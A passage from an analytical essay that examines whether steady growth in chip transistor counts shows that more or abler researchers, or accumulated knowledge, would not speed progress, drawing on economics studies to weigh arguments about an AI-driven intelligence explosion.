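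The results also depend on the equation's assumption that only research effort and rising difficulty changed researchers' output between 1971 and 2014. If better tools or discoveries in other sciences also raised output, difficulty must have risen faster than a β of 0.19 implies, and those tools and discoveries would have kept some growth going even with a fixed number of researchers.

### Which research counts

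The most obvious weakness in the factor of 18 is that chip firms do a lot of research unrelated to fitting more transistors on a processor. Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each firm's research concerned semiconductors, and they tried several ways of adding it up. The table shows their figures for the rise in effort. The last two columns are calculated from the research equation with λ = 1.

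| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | r | Growth in 2014 with effort at its 1971 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.2 | 9% |
| Only semiconductor research, according to each firm's patents | 8-fold | 7.2 | 11% |
| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other chips | 11-fold | 6.3 | 10% |
| All research at specialised chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other chips | 26-fold | 4.6 | 8% |
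| Intel only | 347-fold | 2.6 | 5% |

Intel's 347-fold rise is a poor guide to the industry. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of the rise reflects its growth from a small company into a very large one.

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) argue that even the eightfold estimate may be too high. Firms now also make solar cells, light sensors and many other semiconductor products. If half of semiconductor research went into such products, the relevant effort rose only fourfold. A fall in the average ability of researchers could cancel the remaining increase. If the firms also became so old and bureaucratic that their researchers achieved half as much, the work needed for each doubling would have declined.

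The paper also includes a letter from someone who had worked at two of the firms in the data. This person wrote that much of the engineering at such companies goes into amplifiers, radio parts, power supplies and sensors, for which transistor density often doesn't matter.

Guzey and colleagues call it extremely unlikely that effort stayed constant, but they aim to show that a few plausible corrections could eliminate the result. In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that the world had the same effective number of researchers working on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. This is a good answer to the extreme case of constant effort, but it does not show that effort rose by a factor of 18.

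The exact size of the rise in effort matters less than one might expect. If effort rose only fourfold and λ = 1, growth with effort held at its 1971 level would still have fallen to about 15% a year by 2014. Even if effort never rose, that would not show that researchers make no difference. It would mean that constant effort produced steady growth, and we could not tell from the history of chips what more effort would do.

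### What counts as an idea

Guzey and colleagues also object to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. Bloom and colleagues define it as whatever raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but it could equally be defined as whatever adds a fixed number of transistors. By Guzey and colleagues' count, chips gained transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Under the second definition, each researcher therefore became about 64,000 times as productive, and ideas became far easier to find.

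Both descriptions are correct, and both fit the research equation. With β at 0.19, every advance lets a researcher add more transistors per year than before, but the increase is not quite large enough to keep the percentage growth per researcher constant. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that ideas have no natural unit and that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper.

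The definition of an idea does not affect the dispute over hardware growth, because steps 1 to 5 are about the percentage by which hardware improves each year. Guzey and colleagues themselves say that the definition is irrelevant to whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth.

The choice of progress measure matters more. Bloom and colleagues often refer to the "density" of chips, but their 35% is the growth in transistors per chip, which rose faster than density. The density of Intel's processors grew by roughly 29% a year on average, or about 25% as a logarithmic rate. With the same growth in effort, this gives an r of 3.8 instead of 5.2. If progress is measured by computation per dollar, r depends heavily on the decade, because growth sped up and slowed down so much.

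Research also takes years to reach the market, so the chips on sale in 2014 owed more to the research budgets of, say, 2009. This delay has little effect on the estimate of r. If effort grows by a steady 6.7% a year, it grew at the same rate five years earlier, so the ratio of the two growth rates stays the same. The delay matters more when spending changes suddenly, because the effect shows up years later and spreads over several generations of chips.

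### Falling research productivity and the intelligence explosion

Thorstad uses the eighteenfold fall as evidence against an intelligence explosion, though not by way of step 3. Thorstad accepts that researchers matter, but argues that the industry needed "astronomical increases" in labour and capital to keep Moore's law going and cannot keep increasing them at that rate. Other fields show the same decline. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s.

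Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. Even if research productivity declined slowly, the total decline would be large after many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad's argument is better than the one from steady growth, but nobody can consistently rely on both. A shortage of researchers can slow growth only if growth depends on research effort, and according to step 3 it does not.

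But research productivity in chips fell only eighteenfold while the number of transistors per chip rose 3.4 million-fold. With β at 0.19, each doubling of the transistor count made research about 12% less productive, so 14% more effort was enough to keep growth steady. Thorstad is right that difficulty compounds, but effort can compound too, and growth speeds up if effort rises by more than 14% per doubling and slows if it rises by less.

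In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) agree that steady growth in semiconductors has required ever more research, but their model of AI progress has separate terms for rising difficulty and for the help that AI systems give to research. In the model, progress accelerates by itself only if the two terms together exceed a threshold. AI did very little chip research between 1971 and 2014, so Bloom and colleagues' data are evidence of how difficult the problem is, but not of how much AI helps.

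Some of the eighteenfold fall in research productivity may be due to changes within firms rather than to improvements becoming harder to find. If firms became more bureaucratic, or spent more on defending their market position, their research productivity would have fallen even with plenty of easy improvements left. AI researchers in a differently run organisation might avoid that part of the decline, but nobody has measured how large it is.

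### How to tell the explanations apart

The number of researchers must have some effect on growth, because without any researchers nobody would design the next chip. Anyone who claims it has no effect has to argue that the industry always had more researchers than it needed. In that case, firms in 2014 could have dismissed 17 of every 18 researchers and stayed on schedule, which is hard to believe when each generation of chips needs so many specialised teams.

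But the thought experiment is more convincing about cuts than about additions. A project that would fail with a tenth of its staff may gain nothing from having ten times as many people. The research equation doesn't capture this difference, because it uses the same λ for cuts and additions. Bloom and colleagues suspect that λ is lower for a sudden expansion than for a gradual one, since new staff hired in the same year are more likely to duplicate each other's work. Between 1971 and 2014 the industry expanded gradually, at an average of 6.7% a year.

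Sudden changes in R&D spending would be the best evidence. If effort rose by half in a single year and λ were 1, growth should rise from 35% to about 52% once the research reached the market, and then slowly decline. If effort had no effect, growth should not change. If λ were 0.14, growth would rise only to 37%, which nobody could detect amid the large fluctuations in the density of Intel's chips.

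Standard statistical methods have not settled whether research effort affects progress. Erdil and colleagues argue that a measure of research effort should at least predict progress better than the assumption that effort has no effect (λ = 0). In the fields they studied, it often doesn't. This is only weak evidence for "no effect", because when two trends both rise smoothly, it is very hard to tell whether one causes the other.

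Planning makes the problem worse, because firms that hire extra people whenever they risk missing their schedule make growth look unrelated to effort.

A convincing test therefore needs a change in spending that had nothing to do with how hard the research was, such as a new government subsidy or a budget cut forced on a firm by losses in an unrelated business. Recessions are less useful because they also reduce demand for chips. The 1990s would be a good period to examine, since equipment makers sped up then. It would be evidence that effort raises the growth rate if their research spending jumped a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to the technology, but not if it rose only after the faster generations had increased their sales.

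## The quality of researchers: what hiring and the loss of talent show

The history of chips can be evidence against the importance of ability only if chip researchers became more able. Step 2 of the argument is that they "perhaps" did. Nobody has tested this by giving the chip engineers of 1971 and 2014 the same problems. For American researchers as a whole, the best estimate is that average ability fell by half.

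### A growing field recruits further down

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that the average quality of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The number of American researchers grew sixfold over those years, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the people best suited to research tend to go into it first, the number of researchers can grow faster than the population only by taking in less able people.

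Most of the fall comes from the growth of colleges. About 10% of American workers had a degree in 1960 and about 37% in 2017, so the average graduate became less exceptional. The share of graduates who became researchers fell from 5.6% to 3.7%, and this greater selectivity pushed researchers' average ability up slightly.

Ekerdt and Wu inferred all this from pay, because no test of research ability covers the whole workforce. Researchers who left for other graduate jobs had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers who are close to choosing other work are less able than average. The spread of graduates' earnings also widened as colleges expanded, which would happen if the new graduates included many weaker ones. The model assumes that differences in ability caused all of that widening. This is a big assumption, since employers may have started paying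 more for the same difference in skill. An independent study of American wages gives the results some support, as it found a similar decline in the average ability of graduates.

Ekerdt and Wu (2026) provide some more direct evidence in a supplement to the paper, where they compare two groups of young Americans whom government surveys followed from 1979 and from 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more widely spread scores on an aptitude test, while other workers' scores did not shift. Patent data also suggest a decline in ability. Inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after an adjustment for the year of the patent. But later starters were also less experienced in any given year, and Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of starting later from that of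 having less experience. They also cite a Danish study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, which found that the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially when Denmark expanded its PhD programmes. The latest abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data up to 2021, again concludes that average ability halved.

Chip firms may be an exception to this trend. They could have attracted better engineers from other industries, and the spread of chip making to Taiwan, South Korea and China let the industry recruit from large new populations. They could also have done worse than average once software firms began competing for the same graduates. A large rise in average ability looks unlikely, but that is a guess based on other fields.

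If there was no such rise, step 3 fails for researcher quality even if it holds for the number of researchers. But a falling average doesn't show that talent became scarcer. If the number of researchers grows sixfold while their average ability halves, their total ability still grows about threefold, and this can happen without any of the best researchers leaving.

### How spending figures count ability

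Bloom and colleagues' eighteenfold rise in research effort already includes some changes in ability, because they divided R&D spending by the average pay of male graduates. An engineer who earns twice that average counts as two researchers. The table shows this for an imaginary firm, assuming pay is proportional to ability.

| | Starting year | The firm hires abler engineers | All graduates become less able |
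|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Ability of each | 1 | 2 | ½ |
| Pay of each | $20,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| R&D spending | $2 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Average graduate's pay | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Measured research effort | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Total ability | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The method works well in the middle column, where the firm has the same number of engineers but they are twice as good, and measured effort doubles. It fails in the last column, where the engineers became weaker along with every other graduate. Their lower pay reduces the divisor, so measured effort doubles although the firm has no more ability than before. Ekerdt and Wu point out that the right divisor would be the price of a fixed amount of ability, which one cannot calculate from average pay without knowing how average ability changed.

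So the factor of 18 may be too high. If the ability of chip researchers declined at the same yearly rate as that of American researchers in general, it was about 40% lower in 2014 than in 1971. In that case, research effort rose about elevenfold rather than eighteenfold, and the returns to research, r, increase from 5.2 to 6.3, which is well within the range that came from counting different kinds of research. We can't tell from either estimate of the rise in effort how much of it came from the number of researchers and how much from their ability.

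Doubling researchers' ability may raise growth more than doubling their number. Ekerdt and Wu treat the two as equivalent, because they add up everyone's ability and raise the total to the power λ. With a λ of ½, either change would raise growth from 35% to about 49% a year. But λ is below 1 mainly because researchers repeat and obstruct each other's work, and a team that becomes abler without growing may not do this any more than before. If ability multiplies the growth rate directly, doubling it would raise growth to 70%. Abler researchers might still all pursue the same obvious ideas, in which case growth would be closer to 49%. We can't tell from the history of chips which is right, because there was no period in which ability doubled while the number of researchers stayed the same.

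### Were the best people already there?

Scott Alexander discussed a more extreme version of the recruitment problem in "Is Science Slowing Down?", a 2018 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. At a conference about Bloom and colleagues' findings, some participants had suggested that only the best researchers make progress and that these people would have entered the field anyway. Five geniuses would then achieve as much with five ordinary colleagues as with 500,000. If so, the eighteenfold rise in effort came largely from adding people who made no difference, which would explain why growth stayed steady.

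Alexander did not find this sufficient, because a growing population should also produce more geniuses. That is a good reply over the centuries he had in mind, which go back to ancient Greece, but it is weaker for chips because the world's population only roughly doubled between 1971 and 2014. If the industry had employed all the best people from the start, it would have had about twice as many of them by the end. Research effort rose eighteenfold over the same period, and a λ of about 0.24 would make that rise equivalent to a doubling of useful researchers.

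But the industry did not employ all the best people in 1971. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that now makes most of the world's advanced chips, was not founded until 1987. A lot of talent goes unused even in mathematics, which needs hardly any equipment. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed 4,710 teenagers who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Those from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer mathematics publications and received 56% fewer citations than those from rich countries with the same score. They roughly calculate that the whole group would have published 10% more if contestants from poorer countries had been as productive as the rest.

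Price's law lends some support to the participants' suggestion. It is a rule of thumb that about half of a field's papers come from the square root of its number of researchers. If a field grew from 10,000 people to 180,000, its leading researchers would increase from 100 to 424, or just over fourfold. But a few people can dominate a field without being more talented. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) mathematically models a community in which researchers have to absorb others' discoveries before they can add their own. As the community grows, its leading edge moves faster and everyone spends more time catching up, so progress speeds up by less and less. The researchers who happen to be up to date, perhaps about the square root of the total, may then write most of the papers until the next major innovation. Firing everyone else in such a field would be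 a mistake, because the next innovation could come from someone who is still catching up.

### Comparing individuals

The Olympiad data also link ability to later achievement. Contestants solve six problems worth seven points each, and the average score in the sample was 16 out of 42. Agarwal and Gaule found that, controlling for contestants' country and year, each additional point was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A typical gap between contestants is 11 points, which corresponds to about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Scores on the hardest problems were better predictors of later work than scores on the easier ones.

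These differences are among people who were all exceptional, so ability evidently still matters near the top of the human range. It seems to matter most for the biggest achievements. An Olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from a top-ten department. The scores also reflect practice, and Agarwal and Gaule do not claim that they measure innate talent.

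However, the study measures individual output, which can differ from what the field as a whole gains. At most four people win the Fields Medal every four years, so if every mathematician became twice as able, the number of medals would stay the same. The number of papers is less strictly limited, but someone else would often have proved the same theorem a little later, and there are only so many university jobs. Agarwal and Gaule cite work by Borjas and Doran, who found that talented Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after 1991 displaced some of the Americans. Counting the newcomers' papers therefore overstates how much American mathematics gained in the short run. Individual output can also understate the gain, because a very good theorem helps many people who did not prove it.

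A study of economists has the same limitation. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* (Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison, 2026) found that PhD graduates of the eight leading American departments produced 60 to 75% more impact-weighted publications than comparable graduates of other American departments. The gap was especially large in the top five journals, which have limited pages. Because the study compares similar graduates, it is also better evidence of what a good department adds than of the effect of the ability people bring to it.

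Evidence on inventors is closer to chip research, but it concerns who becomes an inventor. Aghion and colleagues (2017), in *The Social Origins of Inventors*, linked Finnish men's scores on an army entrance test to later patents. Agarwal and Gaule describe the connection between visuospatial IQ and becoming an inventor as significant but relatively weak. Upbringing also has a large influence on who becomes an inventor. Agarwal and Gaule cite research by Bell and colleagues, which found that US children from the richest 1% of families are ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Ability could still be strongly linked to what inventors achieve, even if IQ is only weakly linked to becoming one.

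### Departments and fields that lost or gained scientists

The effect of able scientists on a group's output is easier to measure when they join or leave for reasons unrelated to their research. Nazi Germany created such a case on a large scale when it dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effect of these dismissals on science departments with that of Allied bombing, which destroyed buildings and equipment. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is a typical difference between departments, while losing 10% of its physical facilities reduced it by 0.05. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the damage from the dismissals persisted in the long run.

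Losing people was thus about four times as harmful as losing the same proportion of facilities, and losing star scientists was especially harmful. Only the finding about star scientists concerns ability, since any dismissal also reduces the number of staff. The ratio can't safely be applied to chips, because a physics laboratory of the 1930s was cheap to replace compared with a modern chip factory, and many scientists of the time needed little beyond a desk and a library.

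Waldinger studied departments, which are much smaller than fields. Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and carried on working, so science as a whole lost less than German science did. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compares American patents in the émigrés' areas of chemistry with those in areas where other German chemists worked. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31% more in the émigrés' areas. Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to these areas, and established inventors did not become noticeably more productive.

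This finding comes closest to measuring a field's progress. The arrival of a few excellent people drew many others into the field, an effect that a comparison of individual careers would miss. But some of the new inventors would presumably have invented something else otherwise, so the gain to chemistry as a whole was probably smaller than 31%. Patent counts also don't measure a growth rate. The émigrés brought German chemical knowledge as well as ability, so even here it is hard to tell whether American inventors benefited from the émigrés' knowledge or their ability.

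### Liang Mong-song

The same difficulty arises in the best-known case from the chip industry. Liang Mong-song, a senior research engineer at TSMC, left in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. Samsung was behind TSMC in making chips for other companies, but in early 2015 it started mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, some months before TSMC could produce chips in volume with its comparable 16-nanometre process. (These figures are names for generations of technology and no longer correspond to any length on the chip.) TSMC accused Liang of passing on trade secrets, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of the year.

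In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, which was having trouble making 28-nanometre chips well. SMIC was producing 14-nanometre chips by the end of 2019, and in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. In a resignation letter in December 2020 (he ultimately stayed), Liang wrote that his team of over 2,000 engineers had taken the company's technology from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years. TSMC had taken roughly seven years to go from mass production at 28 nanometres to mass production at 7.

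Two rival firms improved quickly after hiring the same person, which is hard to attribute to luck alone. But this is not a clean experiment, because both firms also spent billions on the effort and other experienced engineers joined them. We also don't know how fast either firm would have improved under someone else.

Even if Liang deserves most of the credit, these firms were catching up. Intel had been selling chips with the same new type of transistor since 2012, three years before Samsung's 14-nanometre chips, and TSMC had mass-produced 7-nanometre chips since 2018. A follower knows that the goal is achievable and roughly which approach works, and can buy machines that suppliers have already debugged with the leader. Hiring someone who has done it before can save the follower years of failed experiments. Moore's law, however, describes how fast the best chips in the world improve. TSMC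 kept advancing without Liang, and the best chips would probably have been much the same in 2015 and 2023 if he had retired in 2009.

SMIC's later difficulties show that expertise could not replace the most advanced lithography machines. These machines print with extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength allows finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export controls have kept them out of China. SMIC therefore has to print its finest layers in several passes with older machines, and each pass adds cost and another chance of misalignment. TSMC also made its first 7-nanometre chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, so SMIC got about as far as others already had with similar equipment. Liang wrote in his letter that work on the key technologies for 5 and 3 nanometres had begun, but that full development could not start until extreme ultraviolet machines arrived.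 Better engineers can get more out of old equipment, but each further step is more expensive for them than for a rival with the newer machines.

### What very high pay shows

In 2025 technology companies began offering a few AI researchers more than most star athletes earn. *The New York Times* reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, who was 24, for about $250 million over four years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The companies evidently think that some researchers are worth far more than others, but the offers don't show how much these researchers speed up the whole field.

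But a small improvement can be worth a lot to a firm that spends enough on computing. A company that spends $50 billion a year on it gains $100 million if a researcher makes its use of the machines 0.2% more efficient. Deitke's reported pay is about $62 million a year. So salaries may have risen because computing budgets did, even if good researchers improve efficiency no more than they used to.

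Competition raises pay further. Suppose two laboratories are each a year away from the same breakthrough, and a star researcher would save a month for whichever one hires them. The field gets the breakthrough after eleven months in either case. But the hire decides which laboratory gets there a month before the other, and that could be worth billions if the winner gets most of the customers. The star's pay would reflect the value of that lead, even though the field gains only a month. If the star then moves to the other laboratory, the field may gain nothing from the move.

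A recruit may also know what a competitor has tried and not published. Liang had the same kind of value for Samsung and SMIC, and such knowledge does not directly advance the frontier. The pay is therefore good evidence that firms expect some researchers to get them results sooner than others would, but poor evidence of how much faster AI would improve if all researchers were that good. It is even weaker evidence about chips, because these offers went to people who build AI models, not people who work on manufacturing.

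### Beyond the human range

All of this evidence compares people with other people. An Olympiad winner has the same kind of brain as everyone else, thinks at about the same speed and also needs sleep. An AI system that did chip research could differ from the best human engineer by far more than that engineer differs from an average one, and the studies include no data on differences that large.

Extrapolating the Olympiad results beyond the top score is of little use. A perfect score is 42, so the test cannot distinguish between two people who solve everything. If citations kept rising by 4.3% per point, someone with an imaginary score of 200 would receive nearly 800 times as many as a contestant with 42. That figure is not credible, but the data provide no particular point above 42 at which to stop extrapolating.

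Returns to ability could level off because something else becomes the limit, as SMIC's engineers found when they lacked a machine, although a much abler team might find a way to make chips without it. Returns could also rise suddenly. Chimpanzees vary in intelligence too, but a careful study of how the most intelligent ones use tools would not have predicted that humans, a fairly similar species, would build chip factories. There may or may not be another such threshold above human intelligence.

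A laboratory that hires ten times as many people usually has to accept weaker candidates, which is the effect that Ekerdt and Wu measured. It could run ten times as many copies of its best AI researcher without lowering average ability, because every copy would be as able as the original. But the copies would share the same blind spots and would probably waste more effort trying the same things than the same number of different people would. This would lower λ unless the laboratory found a way to make its copies think differently.

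## Accumulated knowledge and production experience

Chip researchers knew far more in 2014 than in 1971. In step 2 of the argument, this knowledge is one of the inputs that rose, and the conclusion in step 3 is that it made no difference to the growth rate. That can't be literally true, because work on the next generation of chips would stop if every engineer forgot how to make them and the manuals disappeared. It could still be that researchers need a certain amount of knowledge and that more doesn't speed them up. Steady growth is poor evidence for that too, because knowledge both helps and hinders research.

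### How knowledge helps and hinders

Earlier results make new ones easier to find. An engineer who can look up why very thin insulating layers leak current doesn't have to spend two years finding out. But each improvement can be made only once, and people tend to make the easiest ones first, so the remaining ones tend to be harder. As results accumulate, newcomers also have more to learn before they can add anything. These three effects are called help, depletion and burden below.

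Depletion, burden and help all grow as the technology advances, so we can measure only their combined effect from the history of growth. In the research equation, this combined effect is the difficulty parameter, β, which equals depletion plus burden minus help. With a β of 0.19, each doubling of the transistor count made research about 12% less productive. The table gives three invented sets of effects that all lead to this figure. The changes multiply, so the second row is 1.5 × 0.65 × 0.9, or about 0.88.

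| Change in research productivity per doubling of the transistor count | Help | Depletion | Burden | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge makes no difference | 0% | −12% | 0% | −12% |
| Moderate effects | +50% | −35% | −10% | −12% |
| Large effects | +100% | −45% | −20% | −12% |

Growth would have been equally steady in all three cases. In the last case, the growth rate never rises, even though earlier results double researchers' productivity every two years.

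### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (2009) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that as knowledge accumulates, inventors have more to learn before they can add to it. They can study for more years, or they can learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but they needed Federico Faggin to turn it into a working chip, which neither of them really knew how to do.

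Jones used 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999 and found the ages of about 56,000 inventors by matching names and postcodes to public records. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among inventors who got their first patent between the ages of 25 and 35, the age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents, which suggests they were specialising. Teams grew in all 36 technical fields in the data, and the other two trends appeared in most of them.

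Patents that built on more earlier patents had larger teams and more specialised inventors, but Jones was surprised to find that these inventors were hardly any older. In 31 of the 36 fields, the average age at first patent was about 29. Jones's explanation is that people choose their field partly by how hard it is to enter. If a field has more to learn, those who enter it learn a smaller part of it instead of studying for longer.

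These trends are too small to explain much of the eighteenfold fall in research productivity in chips. At 0.66 years per decade, inventors in 2014 started just under three years later than in 1971, less than a tenth of a career. If teams kept growing at the same pace, and the extra people contributed only the knowledge that each inventor now lacked, an invention in 2014 took about 1.7 times as many people. Together, the two changes would roughly halve research productivity. The burden may well be heavier in chips than in the average field, and neither measure captures the ideas that specialists may miss because they require knowing two fields. But teams can also grow for unrelated reasons, such as cheaper communication.

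Along with depletion and bureaucracy within firms, growing barriers to turning ideas into products may explain some of the rest of the decline, as the forum essay *against the burden of knowledge* suggests. AI researchers would not automatically avoid those barriers.

### Would AI researchers escape the burden?

Jones's argument starts from the fact that people cannot hand over their knowledge the way they hand over a machine. Everyone is born knowing little and learns at a limited speed. An AI system also has to learn, but its owner can then copy it along with everything it has learned. Training one system could therefore replace the education of thousands of engineers. If the system learned optics, chemistry and circuit design, it would also need less help from other specialists on problems that involve all three.

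In Jones's model of economic growth, the burden has the same effect as depletion. In the notation used here, the model gives

growth rate of A = λ / (depletion + burden − help) × growth rate of S.

Jones points out that one can therefore treat the burden as the underlying reason why ideas seem to run out, or as an extra obstacle on top of depletion. Which of these is right makes little difference to growth when the researchers are human, but it matters a great deal when they are AIs, because copying an AI removes the burden without bringing back any easy improvements.

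Suppose the burden only halved research productivity, as estimated above. Researchers who escaped it would get a one-time doubling in productivity, and future improvements would get harder more slowly. If λ is 1 and research effort kept growing as it did from 1971 to 2014, long-run growth would be about 46% a year instead of 35% (both logarithmic rates). In the last row of the table, where the burden is much heavier, escaping it would change a 12% loss per doubling into a 10% gain, so growth would speed up even if research effort stayed constant. If depletion explains all of the fall in research productivity, escaping the burden would have no effect.

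AI systems might avoid only part of the work of learning accumulated knowledge. Process engineers learn some of what they know by working with a particular machine and never write it down, and firms keep much of the rest secret. A system trained on public text would have to acquire this knowledge inside a factory. It would also have to keep up with the many new results that thousands of fast copies would produce.

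### Learning by making things

A different explanation of steady progress gives research a much smaller role. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given aeroplane in a given factory falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built so far doubles. This total is the cumulative production, and the rule is Wright's law:

cost = a × Z^(−w)

Here Z is cumulative production, a is a constant and w determines how fast the cost falls. A typical value of w is 0.32, which makes the 200th item 20% cheaper than the 100th. The usual explanation is that workers and managers get better at a job by doing it. If chips improved for this reason, the industry progressed because it made so many of them, and adding researchers without adding factories might achieve little.

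The trouble is that Wright's law usually looks the same as steady improvement over time. If cumulative production grows at a constant logarithmic rate g, then Z after t years is its starting value times e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = starting cost × e^(−wgt)

so the cost falls by a constant percentage every year. For example, if cumulative production doubles every year and each doubling lowers the cost by 20%, the cost goes from 100 to 80, 64 and 51. "It falls 20% a year" and "it falls 20% per doubling" describe these numbers equally well.

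Wright's law and a pure time trend give different forecasts once production stops growing. After years of doubling annually, cumulative production is about twice the current year's output. If output then stays constant, the next doubling of the total takes two years, the one after that four, and the next eight. Progress therefore slows under Wright's law, but continues at 20% a year under the time trend.

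This rarely happens in practice. Nagy and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory. They fitted six proposed laws to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each law forecast the later part. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and a law of steady improvement over time was almost as accurate. A law based only on annual production, which would apply if large factories were simply cheaper to run, was less accurate over short periods. They dropped a law that combined time and cumulative production because it fitted the past well but gave very poor forecasts.

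Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of the technologies. The values of w were close to the rate at which cost fell divided by the rate at which cumulative production grew, as the derivation above predicts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the forecast errors of the two laws. Forecasts from Wright's law had the advantage of using the actual later production figures, but their errors were still highly correlated with those of forecasts that used only the date.

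Even a perfect fit to Wright's law wouldn't show that production causes progress, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose a product's cost falls 8% a year because of better materials from another industry. Each 1% price cut raises sales by 2%, and demand grows by 9% a year anyway. Sales then grow by 16% plus 9%, or 25% a year. Dividing 8 by 25 gives a w of 0.32, the typical value, even though nobody in this example has learned anything from making the product.

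### Evidence from the Second World War

Separating the two explanations requires a case where production changed for reasons unrelated to cost. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed, mostly regardless of price, and orders rose steeply and then fell. For example, Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. Hours of work per car continued to fall, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current scale of production.

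The table shows their main estimates for three datasets. The time trend covers all cost reductions that did not depend on experience with the particular product.

| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Share of cost decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
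| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that production experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions". The result for hours of labour is the most reliable. With contract prices, the effect of experience disappears if each branch is allowed its own time trend. Lafond and colleagues also cite a study of a factory that doesn't fit the pattern, Boeing's bomber plant in Seattle, where productivity stopped improving when production slowed.

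Neither the time trend nor the effect of experience measures how much researchers contributed. The time trend includes any research done elsewhere, so it can't be read as progress that would have happened by itself. Research on a product may also have grown with its production, since a firm has more reason to study a process it expects to use a lot. The estimates would then count that research as experience. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures on research for each product and say they cannot separate its effect from that of experience. They also mention a study of a chemical company by Sinclair and others, in which costs followed production most closely for the products that had their own research projects.

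The wartime results are hard to apply to chips because the factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas chip makers bring out a new generation every few years. According to Lafond and colleagues, Irwin and Klenow found that experience carried over from one generation to the next in only two of the seven kinds of memory chip they studied. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) suggests, based on data from 28 technologies, that Wright's law may suit a single design made in one factory, while steady improvement over time better describes a technology whose designs keep changing. Production experience therefore probably does more to explain how a given chip gets cheaper than how the industry reaches the next generation.

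### Does a technology's design set its growth rate?

Technologies improve at very different rates. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the costs of 53 technologies as random fluctuations around a steady decline, with a separate rate for each. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* used patent citations to estimate rates for 1,757 technologies, ranging from 1.9% a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8% for some network software. If each technology has its own steady rate, perhaps the rate depends on how the technology works rather than on who is improving it.

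*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a model of how this could happen. In the model, a product has many parts, and changing one part affects d parts, including itself. Inventors pick a part at random and change it, which gives all d affected parts new random costs. They keep the change only if it lowers the total cost of those parts.

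With a single part whose new cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that an attempt succeeds equals the current cost. At a cost of 0.5, half of all attempts succeed; at 0.01, one in a hundred does. Each success halves the cost on average, which also halves the chance that the next attempt succeeds. When parts depend on each other, progress is slower still because several random costs have to turn out well together. In the long run,

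cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single part. If γ is 1, doubling the number of attempts lowers the cost by 50% when d is 1, by 21% when d is 3 and by 7% when d is 10.

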